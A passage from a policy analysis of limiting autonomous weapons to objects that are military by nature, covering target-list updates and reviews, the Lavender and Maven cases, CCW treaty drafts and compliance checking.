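Emergency changes can be faster because they often rely on existing intelligence and preliminary tests, but experts told Vedula and colleagues that a non-routine update for one known threat took weeks or months at best. Changes to an aircraft's flight software took nearly two years, so programmers sometimes put workarounds in the threat data instead, which made later updates harder.

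The Air Force has since tried to speed this up. In a 2024 exercise, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing received an emergency request to update its threat data for a new and complex emitter, according to Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1*. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reports that the wing can now update more than 30 systems within three hours, where updates used to be quarterly. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*, the wing's commander said only that it was "very close" to the three-hour goal. The result also comes from an exercise, which did not include the wait for an enemy to switch on a radar, and in a war that can take months.

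For F-35s and other aircraft, part of the delay comes from moving data. After the aircraft land, sensor recordings go back to centres in the United States, where engineers decide whether a change is important enough for an update (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

Vedula and colleagues conclude that systems will have to adapt within seconds or minutes, and recommend working towards machine learning that reprograms them in flight. That may suit a jammer, but it would give an autonomous weapon the kind of self-changing profile that Article 36 wants to ban. A force that accepts such a ban must tolerate its weapons failing to recognise some new radar modes until people approve an update.

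### Weapons already launched

Updating a list on the ground does not change the copy carried by a munition already in the air. If the weapon has a working link, an operator can suspend the affected entry or end the search. Without one, it will keep using the old list until it strikes, runs out of fuel or reaches its time limit.

A munition without a data link can't receive a new target list after launch, so a cancelled entry can stay in use for as long as the munition is allowed to search. Suppose a force launches such munitions steadily and each one searches for two hours. When a suspension order arrives, the munitions in the air have an hour left on average, and the newest has two. If a ceasefire is announced for noon, the force should launch the last of them before ten. A mine that stays active for six months could remain dangerous long after a ceasefire unless it has a timer or can be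 switched off remotely.

The law is unsettled on how long a legal assessment remains valid after a weapon is activated, and on whether somebody must keep it current. Sari cites a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that left both questions open. Sari thinks the duty to verify continues after launch, so a commander who learns that an entry on the list is wrong should use any working link to the weapons to stop them. The case is harder when the commander chose a weapon without a link although one with a link was available. The need to correct mistakes is a reason to prefer the weapon with a link, other things being equal.

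The enemy can also attack the link. A forged message could recall the weapons or, far worse, add a new target type to their list. Designers can limit the damage by making the weapon accept only messages that remove entries, shrink the search area or end the search, so that a forged message could waste the weapon but not widen its list.

### How often to review: an invented example

Suppose a named-target list has 1,000 correct entries, and each month 1% of the entries that are still correct change status, for example because a barracks becomes a shelter. Changes happen steadily and independently, and no entry changes back. Each review finds every wrong entry, and staff immediately replace it with a correct one. With $T$ months between reviews, the average number of wrong entries is:

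$$1000\left(1-\frac{1-0.99^{T}}{-T\ln 0.99}\right)$$

For short intervals this is close to $5T$, because a typical changed entry waits half the interval for the next review.

| Time between reviews | Average wrong entries | Wrong entries just before a review | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 58 | 114 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 15 | 30 | 4,000 |
| 1 month | 5 | 10 | 12,000 |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews removes an average of 43 wrong entries but adds 3,000 checks a year. Monthly reviews remove only ten more and add another 8,000 checks. If each check takes an hour and an analyst works 1,700 hours a year, monthly reviews need about seven analysts.

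Analysts' time is better spent checking an entry the day before a strike than reviewing entries yearly. With yearly reviews, a randomly chosen strike has about a 1-in-17 chance of using a wrong entry, compared with about 1 in 3,000 when the entry is checked the day before. But a force that wants to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war would need 125 analysts, each working an eight-hour day, to check them all.

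The assumption that reviews find every error matters most. If each review misses a fifth of the wrong entries at random, the average number of wrong entries rises to about 84 with yearly reviews and 7 or 8 with monthly ones. If a fifth of the changes never appear in reviewers' sources, more frequent reviews do not catch them, and the resulting errors would accumulate to more than 100 after five years. Minab resembled this case because the database that reviewers relied on never included the change. Changes are also unlikely to be independent in a real war, since one wave of refugees can turn many barracks into shelters in a week.

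For a class list of ten types with the same monthly rate, the chance that at least one entry is out of date is about 10% after a month and 70% after a year. A single bad entry could affect hundreds of weapons, so the average number of errors is a poor way to judge a class list.

### Pressure to widen the list

Commanders can widen a list without adding a target type, by lowering the confidence threshold, loosening a target profile or enlarging the search area. The weapon will then attack more objects under the same entry. An approval should therefore include those settings, and changing them should require the same authority as adding a type.

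The clearest account of a lowered threshold comes from Gaza and concerns people rather than equipment. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that an Israeli system called Lavender had rated residents by how closely they resembled known militants. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, according to anonymous intelligence officers. One said superiors kept demanding more targets, and the army lowered the score required for an attack on days when too few people met it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts.

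If the officer's account is right, the demand for strikes determined the standard of evidence. A list of objects that are military by nature would have excluded these people, but the same pressure could lower the standard for matching an object to the list. A commander whose weapons return without finding a tank may be tempted to accept a match score of 70% instead of 90%.

Machines also make it easier to keep nominating targets. Israel's former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine could now produce 100 a day. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran within a month, or more than 400 a day. A force that attacks at this rate can use up the targets that analysts spent months preparing, and then has to slow down or approve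 new ones with less study.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Supporters can answer that faster analysis also helps a force find urgent threats, such as a missile launcher about to fire. This is a good reason to give a few types priority, but not to measure success by the length of the list.

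The United States was already using machine recognition to find targets in 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, describes an attack that year near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The software had apparently detected a real vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it. A by-nature list for an autonomous weapon would not have included an ordinary vehicle.

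Shabibi also compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's introduction there in December 2017. The figures below come from Airwars' records, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
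| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the remaining 19 or so deaths.

The comparison does not show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven was introduced, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare them with the rest. Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which counts against the claim that better recognition will automatically protect civilians. If software halves the rate of mistakes but also doubles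 the number of strikes, the number of mistakes stays the same.

In a later case, Central Command's chief technology officer did confirm that Maven had helped identify the more than 85 targets that American forces struck in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about individual American strikes. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as its security forces.

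### Authority to add and authority to remove

Adding a named target takes several approvals, and adding a new type of target to an American autonomous weapon's list may take a new senior review. If removing an entry takes as many approvals, a mistaken entry stays on the list until all of them are given.

The argument for making removal easier is that wrongly keeping an entry does more harm than wrongly suspending it. Suppose staff suspend a radar type for a day on ten occasions, and only one of the doubts turns out to be justified. On nine of those days, the force needlessly gives up unsupervised attacks on that type, though operators can still attack individual radars. On the other day, it avoids striking the wrong objects. Easy removal also lets junior staff act on changes they may be the first to notice, even if they lack the authority to correct a database. If an analyst could have suspended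 the Minab entry in 2019, they would not have had to rely on somebody else finding the note.

There are serious arguments against letting officers suspend entries during a war. An enemy could plant false reports of civilian casualties to get its radars taken off the list. A pilot who is relying on munitions to suppress a certain radar could die if somebody suspends its entry without warning. Officers afraid of blame might suspend entries too readily. Frequent changes also put more versions of the list into circulation, making it more likely that a unit will load the wrong one.

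Separating suspension from deletion can reduce most of these problems. Any analyst, engineer, lawyer or operator with a specific reason could suspend an entry for a few hours, which would automatically warn the units that depend on it. The owner would then have to delete the entry, restore it or extend the suspension. Restoring it should require evidence that resolves the doubt and approval from somebody with the authority to add a type. After a false report, the force would then lose the use of the entry for a few hours, and officers could not quietly put an entry back because they were short of targets.

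The argument for making it easy to remove targets from a list applies mainly to weapons that search for targets on land. Defensive weapons need a different rule. If a junior officer could stop a ship's gun from attacking incoming missiles, a mistaken suspension might sink the ship. The captain or a designated watch officer should decide whether to suspend the gun, because a delay of seconds could be fatal and there are usually few civilians nearby.

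The same reasoning leads to the opposite rule for a no-strike list. One credible report should be enough to add a clinic, but a commander should need strong, recent evidence to remove it.

### Central Command's changes after Minab

Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World, which cites Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building serves military or civilian purposes. Central Command has also added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

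The public information is probably the most useful addition, because it is independent of the military databases. The school, for example, had been present online for years. An AI check of the old database alone would have found a consistent record of a naval base.

Maven cannot correct the official databases, so a false entry can return in the next plan unless someone corrects the master record after an alert. Pentagon officials stress that the software does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. This prevents software from adding targets unchecked, but it also means that even after a strong warning, a target stays on the list until a person removes it. Commanders allegedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike, so an alert would be more effective if it blocked the strike until a named officer had recorded why the target was still valid.

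The value of the checks also depends on their error rates, which the Pentagon has not published. If the software flags 80% of the wrong entries and 10% of the correct ones in the invented list, which has 58 wrong entries among 1,000, it produces about 46 justified alerts and 94 false ones. Analysts then have to investigate 140 entries instead of 1,000. But about 12 wrong entries receive no alert, and staff may trust them more than before because the software has checked them.

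Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defense One argued in March that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Admiral Cooper sees the speed as an advantage, since AI can do hours or days of planning in seconds and helps American forces act before the enemy can react.

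Software can let a headquarters both approve more targets and check each one more carefully, and the balance depends on how the headquarters uses the time saved. If software cuts the work on each target from an hour to ten minutes, the same staff can approve six times as many targets or spend the 50 minutes saved checking each one. Central Command could settle part of the argument over this balance by limiting how many targets each reviewer may approve in a day. Some defence officials and outside experts fear that old or incorrect intelligence will cause more deadly mistakes despite the new checks.

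## Proposals to make the restriction international law

Existing law forbids attacks on civilian objects with any weapon, but no treaty limits autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. An army that confines its autonomous weapons to tanks and radars therefore does so by choice. The ICRC has been asking for a treaty limit on the targets of these weapons since 2021, and governments have discussed one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers.

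### From an example to a rule

Until May 2021, the ICRC called for limits on the types of target without deciding whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. Its position paper that month, ICRC (2021), recommended legally binding rules that would limit what these weapons may attack, "such as constraining them to objects that are military objectives by nature". This category was an example, so a treaty that confined the weapons to, say, vehicles and radars would also have limited the types of target.

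The ICRC's October 2025 paper drops the "such as" and recommends that a treaty restrict both the design and the use of autonomous weapons so that they "only target objects that are military objectives by nature". The paper closes with a list of measures that new rules must combine, and this restriction on targets is the first. The others limit the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the presence of civilians, and require supervision. The ICRC justifies the restriction on the grounds that the status of such objects is stable, and adds that armed forces mostly keep to it already.

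The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes the clause "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature" (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems). This clause is weaker than the 2025 recommendation in two ways. It covers use but not design, so a state could build and sell a munition that recognises lorries as long as nobody switched on that entry in its target list. It also leaves out the word "objects", so a government might argue that a soldier is a military objective by nature. The ICRC's companion clause, a ban on weapons that target people, would fix this second weakness if states adopted both clauses.

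The two clauses also differ in legal force. The ban on targeting people begins "It is prohibited in all circumstances", while the by-nature restriction would join a list of measures for keeping weapons under human control. In the December 2025 draft, that list began "States should ensure". A restriction introduced by those words would be only a recommendation, even in a binding treaty.

### The drafts of the Geneva expert group

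The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts decides by consensus. It concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target these weapons can engage, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected possible provisions in a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks.

The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed five measures for human control. The second was to limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. The fifth was to keep the weapons inside a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC cites it as an earlier form of its own restriction, but the wording is looser than the ICRC's. Additional Protocol I does not define "military objects", so the phrase could mean objects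 that are military by nature or any object that is a military objective at the time. The second reading would add nothing to existing law except, perhaps, the exclusion of people.

The fifth measure then disappeared. The negotiating text of June 2026, which Sari discusses in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), became a draft report in July, and its paragraph numbers seem to have risen by 24. The definition moved from paragraph 1 to 25, human control from 12 to 36, and predictability from 15C to 39(c). If the order of the December text also held, paragraph 11 in June was the general duty to use these weapons in accordance with the law of armed conflict, with no limit on types of target. Paragraph 12 required human judgement and control through four measures instead of five:

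- 12A concerned the chain of command and the assessment of legal obligations by a human.
- 12B concerned the scale of the operation, and so probably kept the limit on types of target.
- 12C concerned changes that the machine makes to its own mission.
- 12D concerned deactivation and self-destruction.

The words "by nature" almost certainly did not appear in any of them. In its August paper, the ICRC confirms that the July draft lacked the restriction and asks the group to restore it directly after the second measure.

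A rule that requires governments to limit the types of target, but does not name those types, only requires them to have some list of target classes. A government could comply with a list of "lorries, buildings and people", because the rule does not require the types to be military by nature.

The last session weakened the text. On 3 September, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair withdrew a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have. The group adopted its report by consensus the next night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia,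 the United States and others had insisted on further cuts. The final version does not refer to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the chair, who presented the report to CCW members a week later, mentioned that the by-nature restriction had been restored.

### Whether a class list counts as a human choice of target

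Any such rule would apply only to weapons that meet the treaty's definition. Sub-paragraph 1A, which settles some borderline cases, grew out of a dispute about the word "identify". The draft definition covered weapons that "identify, select and engage" a target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the ICRC worried that readers would take "identify" to mean that the weapon sets its own target profile. Under that reading, the Harpy would fall outside the definition, because people compile its library of radar signals. Sub-paragraph 1A of the December text therefore stated that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

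In Sari's account, the June version of 1A covers a weapon if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have already selected the specific target it will hit.

A government that wanted to escape the rules could present its class list as a selection, arguing that "every air-defence radar of these two types in this box" is a group of targets that a commander has chosen. Under the American rules on semi-autonomous weapons, a type of target alone would not count as such a group. The argument also fails under 1A, because a list of radar types describes characteristics, and that is not enough to take a weapon out of the definition.

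The harder cases lie between a group of targets that people have selected and a class of targets. Four rocket launchers that a drone filmed in a field ten minutes ago are a selected group, even if the munition's software selects which one to hit. All launchers of that model within 400 square kilometres are a class. As the search area shrinks, the distinction blurs, and "all the tanks in this fenced depot" could be either. A workable test would be whether people have located the members of the group before launch. If they have not, the weapon's sensors have to find the targets, and the weapon should stay within the definition.

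A weapon outside the definition would be exempt from every limit in the treaty, including those on area, duration and supervision. Without such a test, an army could even argue that the treaty did not apply because its target list was short and respectable.

### Governments for and against a binding limit

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published in November, gives a higher count because it also includes states that are only open to negotiating one.

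Neither figure measures support for the by-nature restriction, because a state can want a treaty and still object to a rule that would keep its drones from attacking supply lorries. In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol at the end. Løvold (2026) points out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their proposal did not outline any specific prohibitions or restrictions.

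Supporters' main reason is legal clarity. Austria warned at a preparatory meeting in September that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also said that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing.

Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under Russia's approach, a government could adopt, widen or drop a by-nature list by itself. Russia also expected autonomy to reduce harm in war, a claim that depends heavily on what the alternative weapon would be. The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty,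 according to the legal news service Jurist. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia both consider existing laws sufficient.

Other large military powers took less definite positions. Britain wanted a new mandate that had broad support and drew on legal, military and technical expertise. China supported developing rules within the CCW, as long as the next step was acceptable to all. France said it could live with the chair's draft of 3 September, and stressed that the draft was not a treaty.

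Existing law is partly sufficient. The ICRC says that a rigorous legal review should already lead a state to many of the limits it proposes. But it also observes that states disagree about which limits follow from the present rules, and two reviewers could approve very different target lists in good faith. A treaty would replace those separate judgements with a common one.

The by-nature restriction also goes further than existing law. It would forbid a commander to send an autonomous weapon against enemy lorries on a desert road that civilians have abandoned, an attack that may be lawful now. The ICRC describes its proposals as additional to existing law, and argues that states have often restricted a weapon that the general rules did not forbid in every case, because they judged the danger greater than the military benefit. Opponents therefore need to show that the lost attacks are worth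 the risk to civilians, not just that present law is sufficient. Supporters have to explain why an army whose radio links are jammed should give up these attacks when its enemy might not.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide what should follow the expert group's report. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair-designate of the responsible committee, had offered a draft mandate as a compromise. It provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

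Jurist reports that American and Russian opposition was enough to prevent the conference from adopting a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the CCW works by consensus. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is over. The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

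The outcome leaves the by-nature restriction neither adopted nor ruled out. Supporters can propose it again in 2027, but the last agreed text does not give them an easy starting point. Uncertainty about legal form also affects the bargaining, because a government may accept strict wording in a document it expects to remain voluntary but resist the same wording in one that is to become law.

### How anyone could check compliance

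A by-nature rule would be hard to check because a lawful and an unlawful weapon can be the same model, differing by only one line in a file. The ICRC noted in its 2021 paper that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, can turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Adding lorries to a target list may also require only such a change.

Inspectors could open a sample of munitions and read the lists. If one munition in ten carried a forbidden entry, a random sample of 20 from a large stock would have an 88% chance of including at least one such munition. But technicians could load the forbidden entry after the inspectors had left. Governments would also resist inspections, because an enemy could learn from a library of radar signals which of its transmissions they had recorded. A weapon that relies on a neural network may have no readable profile, so inspectors would have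 to show it pictures of buses and lorries and watch how it responds.

Inspection works better on parts that an update cannot change. A munition whose only sensor is a radar receiver cannot recognise a lorry that emits no radar signal, whatever target list it carries. A rule on design could use such physical limits, or require weapons to reject any list that a national authority has not digitally signed. A rule on use alone can do neither, so the loss of the references to design matters, including for exports, where a buyer can load its own list. Armenia told the expert group that it would have liked the text to cover the transfer and diversion of these weapons.

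Declarations would be easier to arrange than inspections. Each state would publish the types of target that its autonomous weapons may attack, such as "air-defence radars and self-propelled guns", and keep the target signatures secret. Outsiders could not confirm a declaration in peacetime, but other governments could point to the contradiction if the state's weapons later kept hitting lorries. Declarations would also show how each state understands "by nature", since a state that listed bridges or motorways would be following Dinstein's catalogue rather than the ICRC's examples. But they would also tell the enemy which vehicles the weapon will ignore, although it would probably work this out from the strikes anyway.

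Logs could record what a weapon was set to attack and what it matched. The launcher would store the version of the list, the threshold, the area and the name of the officer who activated the weapon. The image that triggered the strike would be lost with the munition unless the munition first sent it over a working link. The attacker would also keep the log and could alter it. One remedy is to deposit a digital fingerprint of each list with a third party before use. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, which does not reveal the contents but no longer matches if anybody changes them. An investigator could then check whether the list that a government hands over matches the fingerprint it deposited, though not whether the weapon carried that list. The removal of traceability from the expert group's report leaves less support for any such duty.

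Investigators who arrive after a strike first have to establish that software chose the target. The Azov corps's drones can attack lorries with or without an operator's decision, so investigators cannot infer anything about the drones' target list from a burnt-out lorry alone. Software's role is easier to establish for the Russian drones that have computers and no antennas, because nobody could have been steering them at the end of the flight.

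The investigators then need several strikes to distinguish a forbidden entry on the list from a false match. In the invented example of the road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, a weapon limited to armour would hit something other than armour in 10% of its strikes, while one that also listed trucks would do so in 88%. If the errors are independent, the probability of three strikes in a row on unarmoured vehicles would be about 0.1% with the first list and 69% with the second. The errors are not independent if the software always mistakes a certain tractor for a listed target, so investigators would also have to test the profile against the vehicles that were hit. A force that widened its list for a single night would probably escape detection.

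The drafts left this work to the attacker. The GGE on LAWS wrote in its December text that states must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, and should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Both measures are useful, but neither lets outsiders see the list. The American investigation of the Minab strike was also internal, and the public had still not seen it in October. If states declared target types and deposited fingerprints, outside investigators could compare these with the wreckage, and would probably expose a state that routinely broke the rule.

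### What the mine treaties achieved

The closest precedent is the law on mines, which detonate automatically when something matches a crude profile. The ICRC traces it back to 1907, when states agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. The CCW's first protocol on landmines followed in 1980. States soon found it insufficient and in 1996 adopted a stricter version, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines may stay active. A year later most states decided that restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in a separate treaty, though anti-vehicle mines remain lawful.

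The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines shows that a treaty can separate weapons by type of target, since it covers mines designed to be set off by a person and leaves out those designed for vehicles. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people borrows its language about the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. But the 1997 treaty distinguishes mines by their design, so an inspector can measure the pressure that sets off a mine, and a government can count its stock and destroy it. A by-nature restriction on use is more like the 1996 rules on landmines, which depend on how soldiers use a lawful device in the field. Most states judged those rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines.

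The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a better model for drafters. It exempts certain weapons from its ban if they have fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage "a single target object" and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. An engineer can examine these features before anyone fires the weapon. A protocol on autonomous weapons could define permitted sensors and locked target libraries in a similar way.

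The ICRC credits the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty with vastly reducing the number of mine victims, but concedes that some military powers will not give up mines before their potential adversaries do. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left, citing the threat from Russia. The American and Russian governments can block a treaty restricting weapons to military objectives by nature if it is negotiated inside the CCW. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could go ahead without them, as the mine treaty did, but it would not bind them.

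According to the ICRC, the most successful weapons treaties came before the weapons reached the battlefield, as with blinding lasers. It says the by-nature restriction would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed autonomous weapons for other kinds of target. It is largely too late for that, because Ukrainian drones can already recognise lorries and strike them without an operator. As they did with mines, states would now be asking armies to give up a capability already being used in war.
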